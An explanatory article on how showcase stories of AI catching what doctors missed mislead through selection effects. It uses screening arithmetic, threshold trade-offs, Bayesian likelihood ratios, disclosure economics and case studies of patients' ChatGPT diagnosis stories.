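# Selection effects in showcase examples used to argue that AI beats experts

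## How to count hits, misses and false alarms

A showcase example is one case, or a few, chosen because an artificial intelligence (AI) system succeeded where experts failed, and presented as evidence of the system's ability. Companies use such cases in their marketing, journalists build articles around them, and patients tell them about their own illnesses. Because of this selection effect, the examples show the AI doing well however it performs the rest of the time. Many come from medicine, especially the reading of scans, where a biopsy or a few years of waiting can usually settle who was right.

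In a typical showcase example, a woman has a routine mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and the radiologist sees nothing wrong. The hospital also runs an AI system on its scans, and the system marks a small spot. A biopsy finds an early cancer. "AI caught what the doctor missed" accurately describes this case, but whoever tells the story usually wants the listener to conclude also that the AI is better than the doctor at finding cancer, and that patients would be safer if it read their scans.

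Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026) is a real headline of this kind. Over two months, an AI system called DAMO LiON read liver scans from more than 10,000 patients and helped doctors find 15 tumours they had overlooked, which changed those patients' treatment. The article omits how many patients the system wrongly flagged and how many tumours it missed that doctors found.

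### An invented screening programme

To see why those counts matter, suppose 10,000 people are screened for a cancer and 60 of them have it. A doctor and an AI system each look at every scan without knowing the other's verdict, and decide whether to flag the person for further tests. The AI flags 51 of the 60 people with cancer and 497 healthy people. The doctor flags 45 of the 60 and 298 healthy people.

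The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of people examined who have the disease. Here it is 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader flags. The AI's sensitivity is 85% (51 of 60) and the doctor's is 75% (45 of 60). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom a reader does not flag. The AI's specificity is 95% and the doctor's is 97%. Each person without the disease who is flagged is a false positive, or false alarm.

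On these figures, the AI finds six more cancers than the doctor and raises 199 more false alarms, or about 33 for each extra cancer. Whether the AI is the better reader depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be right. The AI raised 548 alerts, of which 51 (about 9%) were right. The doctor's figure is 45 of 343, or 13%. People regularly confuse this number with sensitivity, and hear "detects 85% of cancers" as "an alert means an 85% chance of cancer". Medical training does little to prevent this mistake. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians from two hospitals and to 56 students. On the prostate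 cancer problem, 80% of the physicians got the predictive value wrong, about the same as the students. The sample is small, but the paper cites an earlier study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed a similar problem about breast cancer.

This assumes that someone knows who the 60 are. The test or follow-up used to identify them is called the reference standard. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious spots on scans, lists biopsy, later imaging and review by other clinicians among the possible standards. A screening programme tests the people it flagged and waits to see what happens to the rest, rather than biopsying all 10,000.

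Follow-up is needed to find interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening test and before the next one is due. If a study skips it, the study won't count cancers that neither reader flagged. The invented programme has five of these. Leaving them out would inflate the AI's sensitivity to 93% (51 of 55) and the doctor's to 82%. The FDA uses the term "verification bias" for the distortion caused by analysing only verified cases.

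Follow-up can also lead a study to count too many misses. The US National Cancer Institute's entry on *interval breast cancer* separates "missed" interval cancers, which were present when someone read the scan, from "true" ones, which developed later. If a study counts every interval cancer as a miss, its total will include some tumours that the reader could not have detected.

### The eight cells

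Sensitivity and specificity describe each reader separately, but a story about AI catching what a doctor missed compares the two on the same patient. Counting such cases requires a table that records both readers' results for each patient.

| Who flagged the person | Has the disease | Healthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 41 | 150 |
| AI only | 10 | 347 |
| Doctor only | 4 | 148 |
| Neither | 5 | 9,295 |
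| Total | 60 | 9,940 |

Every "AI caught what the doctor missed" story in this programme comes from the cell of 10 people whose cancer only the AI caught. This selection rule (the way the cases to show were chosen) leaves out the 4 people whose cancer only the doctor caught. It also leaves out the 347 healthy people whom only the AI flagged, some of whom may have had an unnecessary biopsy. Of the 357 alerts that only the AI raised, 10 were right. That is under 3%, compared with 9% for all the AI's alerts, because most of its correct alerts were on people the doctor had also flagged.

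A critic of AI could mislead in the same way by choosing true stories from the other cells, about the four cancers the software missed or the several hundred false alarms.

The size of the "AI only" cell is also a poor guide to which reader is better. The AI found 51 of the 60 and the doctor 45, so the number that only the AI found could be anything from 6 to 15, depending on how much their catches overlap. The AI's solo catches always outnumber the doctor's by six, whatever the overlap. Two equally good readers who tend to notice different things would produce plenty of examples of each catching what the other missed. Real readers do differ in what they notice. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (2026), AI alone detected 66 of 454 cancers on mammograms and radiologists alone detected 38. The cancers each side misses can also differ in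 size. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) looked at 26 cancers on which the two sides had disagreed. Those the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 for those the humans missed.

Some of the 10 may be cancers that grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms or death. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method. A biopsy would confirm such a case as a hit, and it would make as persuasive an example as any other, even though the patient gained nothing from the detection.

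Statisticians call this layout a two-by-four table, and studies seldom print it. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Vali, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examined 100 published comparisons of medical tests of all sorts. In 90 of them, some patients received more than one of the tests, so the researchers could in principle have filled in all eight cells. Only 9 of the 90 reported the data. Even readers who look up the journal article behind a news story may not find the missing numbers.

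### The same AI with a rarer disease

The same AI could be used in a population where the disease is ten times rarer, with 60 cases in 100,000 people. If its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 51 of the 60 cases, but it also flags 4,997 healthy people, and its positive predictive value drops from 9% to 1%. If it overlaps with the doctor as before, there are still ten cancers that only the AI caught, and a newspaper could print the same ten stories. There would also be about 3,490 healthy people whom only the AI flagged.

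Hefter and colleagues quote a calculation of this kind from Germany's public health institute. For a rapid COVID test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, 2.0% of positive results are correct when 5 people in 10,000 are infected, and 81.6% are correct when 1,000 in 10,000 are.

The effect makes AI look better in laboratory tests. Researchers often use an enriched case set, with far more diseased or difficult cases than ordinary practice, because they would otherwise need an enormous number of scans to get enough cancers. If half the cases in a test set had the disease, the AI above would show a predictive value of 94%. The FDA permits enrichment but warns that predictive values from such a set are biased, and that readers may change their behaviour once they sense that disease is common in it.

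### Where to set the alarm

An AI system of this type usually gives each scan a score, and somebody has to set the threshold above which a score counts as an alert. With a lower threshold, the system catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. A system that flagged every scan would be useless, even though it would catch all 15 cancers that the doctor in the invented programme missed and could supply 15 true stories.

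*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) shows the trade-off on real data. The team ran one commercial system on Norwegian screening mammograms from 2004 to 2021 and counted the cancers among the top-scoring 1%, 2%, 3% and 10%. The sample contained 7,789 cancers, a base rate of about 0.8%. The last two columns here are calculated from their counts.

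| Share of examinations flagged | Cancers among them | Share of all cancers | Flags without cancer | Flags that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3,942 | 50.6% | about 6,200 | 39% |
| 2% | 4,813 | 61.8% | about 15,500 | 24% |
| 3% | 5,215 | 67.0% | about 25,300 | 17% |
| 10% | 6,238 | 80.1% | about 95,500 | 6% |

As the threshold falls, each additional cancer found comes with more false alarms. Going from 1% to 2% adds about 11 false alarms per additional cancer, while going from 3% to 10% adds about 69. An honest description of this system needs at least one full row of the table, because "finds 80% of cancers" and "four in ten of its alerts are right" are both true of it, but at different settings. Researchers often plot the whole trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with sensitivity on one axis and the false-alarm rate on the other. Changing the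 threshold moves a reader along its curve. A reader who is better at telling cancer from healthy tissue has a higher curve.

Doctors have thresholds too. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026), 21 Dutch radiologists scored how suspicious each mammogram looked during their normal work, over 40,829 readings. They flagged 2.26% of examinations. By the study's estimate, flagging one percentage point more would find another 0.29 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and flagging one point less would miss 0.65 that are now found. The Dutch programme aims to recall fewer than 2.5% of women, whereas two American studies cited in the paper put the best rate at 7–9% and 12–14%. Some of a Dutch radiologist's "misses" therefore result from a deliberate policy of sparing healthy women from recall.

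A cancer counted as "missed" may also be one where the doctor did see something. The Norwegian system's top 1% of scores included 147 examinations that radiologists had passed or cleared and that were followed by an interval cancer. In 51 of these, one or both radiologists had marked the scan for discussion, and in 21 of those 51 the woman had come back for more tests, which found nothing.

A fair contest therefore has to match the thresholds and specify the comparator, meaning the people, tools and working conditions the AI is measured against. When the AI flagged 3% of examinations, close to the 3.2% of women whom the Norwegian programme recalled, it found 67.0% of the cancers. The programme's radiologists, working two to a scan and meeting to settle doubtful cases, found 76.7%. That comparison probably favours the radiologists, because a cancer that they missed and the AI flagged counts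 in the AI's favour only if it surfaced within two years. AI can do better than single readers. When *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025) set an AI's threshold to match the average human reader's sensitivity, the AI wrongly recalled 107 breasts and the average reader 184.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that AI beats doctors may mean that AI alone outperforms an expert, that an expert using AI outperforms one without it, or only that AI once succeeded where an expert failed. The Xinhua article makes all three claims within a few paragraphs. It reports that the model was more accurate than general radiologists, that physicians using it became 11.5% more sensitive to malignant tumours, and that it helped to catch the 15 overlooked ones, the result featured in the headline.

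The FDA's guidance *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) has separate sections for "standalone" performance, meaning the software by itself, and "clinical" performance, meaning clinicians using the software. Research studies don't always report both. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found 67 diagnostic studies that compared people with and without AI, but only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone.

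The available figures are not always consistent. For fractures on CT scans, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026) reported pooled sensitivities of 89% for AI alone, 83% for unaided doctors and 88% for doctors with AI. Specificity was 92–93% in all three groups. The figure for doctors with AI comes from only three studies, so the ordering is weak evidence. For cancer imaging, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) reported that clinicians' sensitivity was 66% without AI and 79% with it, and their specificity was 82% and 87% respectively, but it did not find the overall difference statistically significant.

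The eight cells show why an AI that does well on its own may not do well when paired with a doctor. If the programme recalled everyone whom either reader flagged, it would find 55 of the 60 cancers and raise 645 false alarms. If it recalled only the people whom both flagged, it would find 41 cancers, fewer than the doctor finds unaided, and raise 150 false alarms. The results for a doctor who sees the AI's alerts before deciding could fall between these two or outside them. They depend on how she handles the 357 extra alerts, of which 10 are right, and on whether the AI's failure to flag the 4 cancers she would have caught without it leads her to dismiss them. Only a study of doctors using the system can measure those results.

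Showing that AI once succeeded where an expert failed requires no such study, only one person in the "AI only" cell of the disease column. One person in the "doctor only" cell likewise shows the reverse. Both claims are true in the invented programme.

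## What one chosen success can prove

In the invented screening programme, the AI found ten cancers that the doctor had missed among 10,000 people, or one per 1,000. Suppose a much poorer system would find one such cancer per 10,000 people. A hospital has bought one of the two systems, outsiders don't know which, and a newspaper prints a true story about a cancer that the AI found there after the doctor missed it. How strong is this evidence that the hospital has the better system?

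The usual tool for such questions is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the system is good divided by its probability if the system is poor. By Bayes' rule, a listener multiplies their initial odds by this ratio. If someone drew one case at random from the hospital's records and it was a catch, the ratio would be 1/1,000 divided by 1/10,000, which is 10. A listener who began at even odds should then be 91% sure that the system is good.

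Newspapers don't choose cases at random. If this one would have reported any catch it heard of, the story shows only that the hospital's records contain at least one. If p is the chance of a catch in a single case, the chance of no catch in N independent cases is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Cases examined (N) | Chance that the good system has a catch | Chance that the poor system has a catch | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the good system, starting from 50% |
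| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% | 6.6 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63.2% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 1.00005 | 50% |

After 1,000 cases, the good system has probably produced a success story and the poor one probably hasn't, so a story is still decent evidence that a system is good. After 100,000 cases, both have almost certainly produced one, so a story is no longer useful evidence.

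Most listeners don't know N, the number of cases the example was chosen from. A listener who thinks 1,000 and 100,000 cases equally likely should use a ratio of about 1.5, much closer to the figure for 100,000. This is because a poor system rarely produces a success worth showing in 1,000 cases, so if the system is poor, the example was probably chosen from the larger number.

Knowing N and the number of catches makes the catches useful as evidence again. Each catch multiplies the odds in favour of the good system by 10, and each case without a catch multiplies them by 0.9991 (0.999 divided by 0.9999). Ten catches in 10,000 cases favour the good system by about 1.2 million to 1. A single catch favours the *poor* system by about 800 to 1, because the good one should have made around ten. The break-even point is about four catches, and a newspaper could print the same story whether the total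 was above or below it.

The Xinhua article on liver scans gave both numbers, 15 catches among more than 10,000 patients, which makes it better evidence than most showcase examples. But the count shows only how often such catches happen, and a system can raise it by flagging more scans. The count also depends on the doctor, because a catch counts only when the doctor misses something. The same AI would have more catches if it worked alongside a more careless doctor.

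### Whose cases count towards N

The relevant N is often larger than the number of cases in any one hospital's records. If 100 hospitals each run the poor system on 1,000 scans, each hospital has a 9.5% chance of a success worth reporting. A journalist who would have written about a success at any of these hospitals is choosing from 100,000 scans.

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller made the same argument about coincidences in 1989. Their "law of truly large numbers", quoted in the essay *Origin of ‘Littlewood’s Law of Miracles’*, is that any outrageous thing is likely to happen in a large enough sample. If a coincidence happens to one person in a million each day, a country of 250 million people will see 250 a day and close to 100,000 a year.

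Diaconis and Mosteller also discussed a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice, in a passage that Singal (2004) reproduces in *Coincidences*. The *New York Times* had put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion. They called this "the correct answer to a not very relevant question", because it is the chance that a given person who buys exactly one ticket in each of two New Jersey lotteries wins both. The newspaper would presumably have run the story whoever had won twice. Two statisticians at Purdue University calculated that the odds of a double winner somewhere in the United States within seven years were better than even.

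People can also select evidence by choosing when to stop collecting it. As a teenager, the physicist Freeman Dyson tested himself and his friends for telepathy by guessing cards. Some early sessions gave spectacular scores, but then the hit rate drifted down towards 20%, the rate expected by chance, and they lost interest. If they had stopped after the good sessions, they would have had impressive results to report. Dyson's remedy was to fix the number of guesses in advance. A company that tries its system at one hospital after another and announces the first striking result has the same problem.

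### Claims that one case can settle

A single confirmed case still proves that something is possible, such as AI finding a tumour that a specialist overlooked. It also refutes the claim that AI can never do this, no matter how many scans someone searched to find the case. This is the best argument for showcase examples, and it's a good argument, because people do make sweeping claims about what machines cannot do, and a counterexample is the quickest way to correct them.

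In medicine, though, a single success may be luck, so it may not support even the possibility claim. The doctor in the invented programme missed 15 cancers. A program that flagged 5% of scans at random would have a 54% chance of flagging at least one of them (1 − 0.95^15). "The computer flagged a cancer that the doctor had missed" would then be true, but it would not show that the computer could recognise cancer. A mark on the exact site of the tumour is better evidence than an alert about the whole scan, because it is less likely to happen by luck.

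Luck is a much smaller concern when the result is complicated and anyone can check it. A correct proof of a hard theorem is correct whether the system found it on its first attempt or its ten-thousandth, and choosing arguments at random would not produce a long, correct proof. The proof is enough to support the claim that the theorem is true, or that an AI system has proved it. The number of attempts still matters for judging how much the result cost and whether the system is likely to solve the next problem.

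A single success is also very weak evidence of reliability, even if nobody selected it. A system that works only 5% of the time can still pass one random trial. A tester needs about 300 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. To show that the AI is better than doctors, the tester also needs the cases in which the doctor was right and the AI was wrong.

The same standard applies to people who argue against AI. One missed cancer disproves an advertisement's claim that the software never misses cancer, but it doesn't show whether the software misses more cancers than doctors do.

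A striking case can also help researchers decide what to test. If an AI system caught a tumour in dense breast tissue that the radiologist missed, researchers might collect several thousand new scans of dense breasts and compare how well the system and the radiologist read them. They should leave out the original case because they knew it was a success before the study began. Including it would noticeably bias a small study.

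### Listeners who allow for the selection

In economists' models, a well-informed listener can often learn something from a chosen example, though a sceptic may feel that it deserves no weight.

Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating with Anecdotes*, study a sender who has n true pieces of evidence and may show only one. Each piece equals the true state of the world plus random noise. The receiver sees the chosen piece and takes an action. Both sides want the action to fit the truth, but the sender wants it shifted somewhat in one direction, and the receiver knows this. For example, a financial analyst might want clients to invest a little more.

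If the receiver expected a typical anecdote, the sender would gain by choosing a slightly rosier one. The receiver anticipates this and discounts the anecdote, so the sender chooses an even rosier one. This stops only when the anecdotes become so unrepresentative that the receiver's action fits the truth poorly, which hurts the sender too. When the sender has many anecdotes to choose from, even a small difference between the sender's and receiver's preferences leads to an extreme choice, although the sender almost certainly has an anecdote very close to the truth.

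The receiver in this model subtracts the expected exaggeration and is right on average. They still lose precision, because extreme anecdotes can be a noisier guide to the truth than typical ones. With some kinds of noise, the receiver would rather hear from a poorly informed sender who shares their preferences than from an expert who doesn't, since the expert has more extreme anecdotes to choose from. If the sender could commit to a selection rule before seeing the evidence, they would generally choose to show the most representative anecdote, and the receiver would learn more.

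Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, ask whether an evaluator would rather see one result drawn at random or the best of k results. The evaluator knows k and has to decide whether to accept, say, a new treatment. The best result is more informative than a random one if the noise in the results follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), but less informative if it follows an exponential distribution, which has a fatter upper tail.

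When noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten draws lies about 1.5 above the true level on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.59. An evaluator who subtracts 1.5 therefore gets a better estimate than a single random draw gives. When the noise is exponential with the same standard deviation, very lucky results are more common and the best of ten is often one of them. Its standard deviation is 1.24, so subtracting the average exaggeration leaves a worse estimate than a random draw.

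This is consistent with the loss of precision that Haghtalab and colleagues describe, because they compare the extreme anecdote with the most representative one the sender could have shown, whereas Di Tillio and colleagues compare it with a random one. The best of ten normal draws is more informative than a random draw but less informative than the most typical of the ten.

Some examiners use this kind of selection deliberately. Candidates for the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teaching posts, draw two subjects and present whichever they prefer. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a "give me your best shot" procedure. If the noise is normally distributed, examiners learn more from it than from setting one subject at random.

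This encouraging result does not apply directly to stories about caught tumours, because a catch either happened or it didn't. Examination performances differ in quality, so the best of several still varies with the candidate's ability. With caught tumours, once N is large, the best result from either a good system or a poor one is "found a tumour that the doctor missed", and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. Showcase examples are more informative where achievements differ in size, as with the hardest problem that a system has ever solved.

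Both models also assume that the listener knows how many results the speaker had to choose from. If the noise is normally distributed, the listener should subtract about 1.5 standard deviations from the best of ten results and about 3.9 from the best of 10,000. A listener who mistakes one case for the other will misjudge the system by more than two standard deviations. Companies rarely state on their showcase pages how many results they chose from.

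### Reading silence as bad news

Outsiders could also learn a great deal from the absence of a success story, if they knew how many scans the hospital had run through its system and were sure it would have publicised any striking catch. Finding no such catch in 10,000 scans would be about 8,000 times as likely with the poor system as with the good one.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the general argument in 1981. Suppose ten sellers have products rated from 1 to 10 in quality, one at each rating. Each seller can prove their product's quality at no cost or stay silent, but can't lie. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, at 5.5, the sellers with products rated 6 or higher will prove it. The remaining sellers' products then average 3, so the sellers at 4 and 5 prove theirs too. The average falls to 2, the seller at 3 does the same, and so on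 until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this process unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism", and the seller's best response is to disclose everything.

Milgrom's result requires that buyers can detect when a seller is withholding something. If they can, a buyer who sees a page of AI successes without a count of false alarms should assume that the count is very high, and companies with low counts should hurry to publish them. In practice, buyers often can't tell that something is being withheld. Many companies don't publish their counts, and buyers often don't assume the worst.

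Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, study persuasion when the audience doesn't know what the speaker knows. In their example, a seller tests a product, and the test usually reveals its quality but is sometimes inconclusive. A seller who learns that the product is good announces it, while one who learns that it is poor keeps quiet, so buyers can't distinguish a poor result from an inconclusive one.

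Suppose half of all products are good and the test works 80% of the time. Of 100 sellers, 40 know that their product is good and announce it. The other 60 stay silent. Of these, 40 know that their product is poor and 20 don't know either way, though ten of those 20 have good products. A buyer should therefore think a silent seller's product has a 1 in 6 chance of being good. A seller who knows their product is poor does better by staying silent than by telling the truth, and the unravelling stops there because the ten uninformed sellers with good products can't prove that they are good. If the test worked only half the time, more of the silent sellers would be uninformed and the chance would rise to 1 in 3, so silence would hide a poor result better.

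Hospitals that use medical AI may often leave out a result because they don't know it. Many may not have done the years of follow-up needed to count the cancers that nobody flagged, so a missing count of those cancers is weak evidence of a bad result. A missing count of false alarms is more suspicious, at least where staff investigated every alert, because the hospital can then count the alerts that turned out to be wrong.

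Real audiences seem to be less sceptical than these theories assume. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they received repeated feedback. Someone who reads an occasional article about AI in medicine gets almost no such feedback.

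*Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory test of an earlier version of the model by Di Tillio and colleagues. One participant played a researcher who could use private information to choose a favourable sample, and another played an evaluator who decided whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

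### Stories against statistics

Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested for decades whether stories persuade people more than statistics do, with mixed results. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 61 papers, found that the answer depends on how emotionally engaged the audience is. Anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when the threat was severe, the issue concerned health, or the audience was personally affected. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the issue didn't concern health, or the consequences fell on other people.

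A patient deciding whether to trust an AI's reading of their own scan meets all the conditions that favour anecdotes. A hospital manager comparing suppliers may meet fewer of them, and someone reading about AI in software engineering may meet fewer still. If the pattern holds for claims about AI, showcase examples should be most persuasive in medicine, where false alarms and missed diagnoses also do the most harm. However, the meta-analysis measured whether people were persuaded, not whether they were wrong, and people persuaded by a story may still reach the right conclusion.

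Anxiety may be part of the explanation. Yang, Saini and Freling (2015), in *How anxiety leads to suboptimal decisions under risky choice situations*, studied its effect on anecdotal bias, their term for relying too heavily on an anecdote when more reliable statistics are available. People waiting for cancer test results are likely to be anxious.

Printing the missing numbers beside the story would help a listener who used Bayes' rule, but it may not be enough for most people. Giberson's *When Stories Compete with Statistics for Attention, Stories Win* describes research on accounting decisions in which anecdotes swayed people even when they had better, directly relevant statistics. Putting people in a more scientific frame of mind and encouraging them to argue against the anecdote each reduced its influence somewhat.

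## Patient stories and company showcases

Doctors have long published case reports, detailed accounts of single patients. A good one records what the doctors knew at each stage, what else they considered, which test settled the diagnosis and what happened afterwards. Patients' stories about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, seldom cover all of this, but readers can use the same points to judge how strong a claim each story supports.

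### The stories as case reports

The most famous story, about a boy called Alex, appeared in TODAY's *A boy saw 17 doctors over 3 years for chronic pain* in September 2023. His pain began when he was four, and his mother, Courtney, took him to doctors for three years. She then typed his symptoms and MRI notes into ChatGPT "line by line", adding that he wouldn't sit cross-legged. ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue attaches to the spinal cord and stretches it. Courtney took the suggestion to a neurosurgeon, who saw the condition on Alex's existing MRI images, and Alex then had surgery for it.

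The diagnosis is well confirmed, but the comparison with 17 doctors is weaker than it sounds. The professionals in the article include a dentist, an orthodontist and an ear, nose and throat doctor, who don't normally look for spinal conditions. A physical therapist had suspected Chiari malformation, an abnormality where the skull meets the spine, so at least one of them had already considered a structural cause. ChatGPT also came last, so it could use the records that others had produced over three years. The article doesn't include the conversation, so readers can't tell whether ChatGPT suggested tethered cord first or after many other conditions. The neurosurgeon recognised the condition straight away, which suggests that an earlier referral to her might have been enough, although she knew what Courtney suspected.

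Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026), a report by the US radio network NPR, begins with Bethany Crystal, who had told her story in a video. She described red spots on her legs to ChatGPT, which replied that she needed "immediate evaluation for possible bleeding risk". Doctors later diagnosed immune thrombocytopenic purpura, an autoimmune disorder that can cause bleeding. Crystal thinks she might otherwise have gone to hospital too late. The report mentions no doctor who had missed the disorder, so her story is evidence that ChatGPT gave good advice about urgency, but it doesn't compare AI with doctors.

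The same report describes Burt Rosen, who has two kinds of cancer and told an AI system about migraines and nausea after sleeping. It asked what position he slept in and suggested a second pillow, and the headaches stopped. The report doesn't mention a doctor confirming the cause, and headaches often stop without treatment.

Phoebe Tesoriere, a 23-year-old teacher in Cardiff, had a much more serious illness. *Woman, 23, hospitalised after putting symptoms into ChatGPT* (Thomas, 2026) reports that doctors misdiagnosed her for more than four years, at one point with anxiety. She gave ChatGPT her symptoms, including epilepsy, loss of feeling and an inability to walk. It suggested hereditary spastic paraplegia, a group of rare inherited disorders that weaken and stiffen the legs. She took the suggestion to her GP, and a genetic test confirmed the diagnosis in August 2025.

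A genetic test is a strong reference standard, but other parts of the article are less reliable. The article attributes the mutation to an MRSA infection when Tesoriere was three days old, whereas NHS 111 Wales' *Spastic paraplegia, hereditary* says that people with the complicated form have usually inherited a faulty gene from both parents. The article gives two of her doctors' earlier explanations, anxiety and Todd's paralysis (weakness that can follow a seizure), but not what else they had considered or whether they were close to ordering the genetic test themselves. The local health board declined to discuss her case.

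*When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026), on OpenAI's own site, tells another patient's story. Lauren Bannon has stiff fingers, palpitations and later severe stomach pain, and a specialist diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis. She enters her symptoms and blood results into ChatGPT and asks what can mimic that disease. It suggests Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid gland, and recommends a thyroid antibody test. Her doctor resists because her other thyroid results are normal, but she insists, and the test shows an antibody level about six times normal. An endocrinologist gets involved, a neck scan reveals two lumps, and a biopsy finds cancer.

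Doctors confirmed the cancer, but in OpenAI's account ChatGPT had suggested Hashimoto's disease rather than cancer, and investigating that disease led to the discovery. Most people with raised thyroid antibodies don't have thyroid cancer, so giving the same advice to thousands of other patients would lead mainly to scans that found nothing or harmless lumps. It also isn't clear that Hashimoto's disease explains the stiff fingers Bannon originally asked about.

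### From 300 million questions to one headline

The number of such stories to expect depends partly on how many people ask ChatGPT about their health. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask it health-related questions each week. OpenAI's earlier *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) gave the figure as one in four of more than 800 million regular users, or about 200 million.

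Suppose that one in 10,000 of the 300 million, or 30,000 people, has a serious condition that doctors have missed and describes it to the chatbot. Suppose also that a tenth of those who get the right suggestion persuade a doctor to test for it, a tenth of these post about it, and newsrooms and companies pick up a tenth of the posts. The table compares a program that picks five conditions at random from a list of 1,000 with one whose suggestions include the right condition for 20% of these patients.

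| Stage | Random guesses | Right for 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with a missed condition who ask | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Right condition among the suggestions | 150 | 6,000 |
| A doctor tests for it and confirms it | 15 | 600 |
| The patient posts about it | 1 or 2 | 60 |
| A newsroom or company picks it up | fewer than 1 | 6 |

The second program produces 60 true and moving stories from one week's users, but gives no useful suggestion to 24,000 people with missed conditions. It would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly suggested a serious disease to just one in 1,000 of the 300 million, it would worry 300,000 people, or 50 for each correct suggestion.

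Apart from OpenAI's user count, these inputs are guesses, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of ten. The user count is also imprecise, because "health-related" covers building a healthier routine as well as puzzling over an undiagnosed illness. OpenAI also reports that healthcare accounts for more than 5% of messages, while *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites an analysis of two million conversations in public chat logs that found roughly 0.55% were health queries. The two samples contain different users and count different things, so the figures needn't agree. But if the number of people asking were lower by the same ratio, the second program would still produce six or seven posts from a week's users.

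The stories pass through five filters on the way, and each removes failures more readily than successes.

The first selection effect comes from who asks. People whose doctor gave them the right answer on the first visit have little reason to ask a chatbot what is wrong with them, so the doctors in these stories have nearly always failed already, whatever their usual record. Worried relatives like Courtney also ask. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 US users sent more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*.

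Selection also occurs when patients decide whether to follow up on a suggestion. Bannon had to argue with her doctor to get a test, and many people would have given up. Others don't take the suggestion seriously. According to Ask Dr. Nandi, a health website, Marly Garnreiter asked ChatGPT about night sweats and itchy skin in early 2024 and dismissed its response. Doctors confirmed a blood cancer nearly a year later, and the old conversation became a story. If she had stayed healthy, she would probably have forgotten it, as other people presumably forget alarming suggestions that turn out to be wrong.

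The third filter is who chooses to post. A patient whose test comes back negative has no diagnosis to announce and is still ill. Patients with a success to report often have good reasons to seek publicity. Courtney wanted to help families with similar problems, and Tesoriere was raising money for a wheelchair.

The fourth selection effect is in which stories people share. In a widely shared Reddit post, a user credited ChatGPT with tracing more than ten years of symptoms to a variant of the MTHFR gene. The Decoder's *ChatGPT helped identify a genetic MTHFR mutation* describes a wave of similar stories from other users. The user's physician agreed that the explanation made sense, and the symptoms mostly disappeared within months of targeted supplement treatment. But The Daily Dot's *My doctor was super shocked* adds that the user had learned of the variant from Function Health, a commercial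 testing company, and that estimates of how many people carry it range from 5% to 20%. If 10% carry it, about 100 of every 1,000 people with unexplained symptoms will have it even if it causes none of their symptoms. A chatbot that always gave the variant as the cause would therefore produce many apparent confirmations.

Retelling also makes stories more impressive. Courtney told TODAY that she "spent the night" at the computer going through everything. Radiology Business' *After seeing 17 different doctors, boy with rare condition receives diagnosis* changed this to "immediate answers", and Medindia then ran *What 17 Doctors Failed to Diagnose, ChatGPT's AI Diagnosed in Minutes*. DailyAI presented Bannon's antibody test as *ChatGPT Spots Cancer Missed by Doctors; Woman Says It Saved Her Life* (2025). Tesoriere's story changed in the other direction. The headline about a woman "hospitalised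 after putting symptoms into ChatGPT" suggests that the chatbot harmed her, but the article credits it with the correct diagnosis.

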